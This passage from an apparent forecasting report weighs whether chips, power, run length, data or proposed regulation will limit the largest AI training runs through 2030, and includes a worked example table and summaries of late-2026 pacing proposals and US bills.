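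This would slow the growth of a developer's total computing more than the growth of its largest run. A 200-day run of 1e29 FLOP needs about 7 million H100e, or 1.5% to 3% of the chips likely to be sold by the end of 2029. *AI in 2030* estimates that frontier runs already used about 2.5% of the world's capacity in 2025. A developer could still find enough chips for a larger run, but it would have to divert more of them from serving users and running experiments.

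### Replacing one input with another

Lengthening a training run is the simplest way to increase its compute without more chips or power. But Epoch AI points out that once runs reach their economic limit of about nine months, developers will need more chips or more sites to keep compute growing at the same rate. *AI in 2030* mentions recent reports that frontier training has settled at about two months, so developers may have already stopped lengthening runs. A 60-day run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 20 GW, more than any campus is likely to have in 2030. Forecasts of the largest run may therefore depend more on its assumed length than on a few gigawatts of power.

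Splitting a training run across several sites, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW network, reduces the power needed at each site but not the total number of chips.

Buyers can get generators and transformers sooner by paying more, because many companies can supply a substitute. Paying more helps less with chips, unless the buyer commits early. Nvidia got most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity partly by placing firm orders well before Google and Amazon did. A developer that offers more money a year later may find that nobody has spare capacity to sell.

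More efficient chips directly ease the power limit. They usually do more work per wafer too, which helps with the chip shortage. But they don't supply the additional training data that a larger run needs.

### A worked example

Suppose chipmakers sell 350 million H100e by the end of 2029, near the middle of the likely range. One developer gets a fifth of them, or 70 million. Half serve users, and 40% of the remaining 35 million, or 14 million, are available for one run. The table shows what happens as the developer gets more power, and then more chips.

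| Change | Campus power | Chips used | 200-day run | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a campus the size of Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.7 GW | 6.5 million H100e | 9e28 FLOP | Power |
| Double the power | 5.4 GW | 13 million | 1.8e29 | Power |
| Raise it to 10 GW | 10 GW | 14 million | 1.9e29 | Chips |
| Use two-thirds of the research chips | 10 GW | 23 million | 3.2e29 | Chips |

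The first doubling of power doubles the size of the run. Chips then become the limit at 5.8 GW, so raising the campus's power to 10 GW makes the run only 8% larger. To use the rest of the power, the developer has to suspend more of its experiments, and by the last row it has almost reached the power limit again.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the supply of chips would allow a training run more than four times as large as a 5 GW campus could support. The gap is much smaller in this report because one run gets only 4% of the world's chips, compared with the 10% to 40% that Epoch AI assumed. On these numbers, power and chips limit a run at nearly the same size, and which limit comes first depends mostly on how the developer divides its chips.

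Data also becomes a problem as runs grow. If all the compute went to pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the first run would go through 100 trillion tokens of good text five or six times, and the last run would go through them about ten times. Later passes would be worth much less than the first pass.

### Deliberate limits on training

Governments or developers could stop a training run well below any physical limit. *AI in 2030* names tight regulation as one of the more credible reasons for a break from the trend, and several proposals from late 2026 would make such a break possible.

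In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the US government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers would have time to build fewer models before 2030, but the models would not necessarily be smaller, because construction could continue during the wait. The power to block training could limit the size of a run directly.

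The Next Web reported on November 30 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure would be easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If so, the limit would mainly restrict pretraining.

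If model ability had a fixed limit, the compute needed to reach it would also fall each year as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a limit that took 1e28 FLOP to reach in 2027 would take less than 4e26 FLOP in 2030.

None of these limits is in force. Congress has three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028, which is still early enough to affect a run in 2030.
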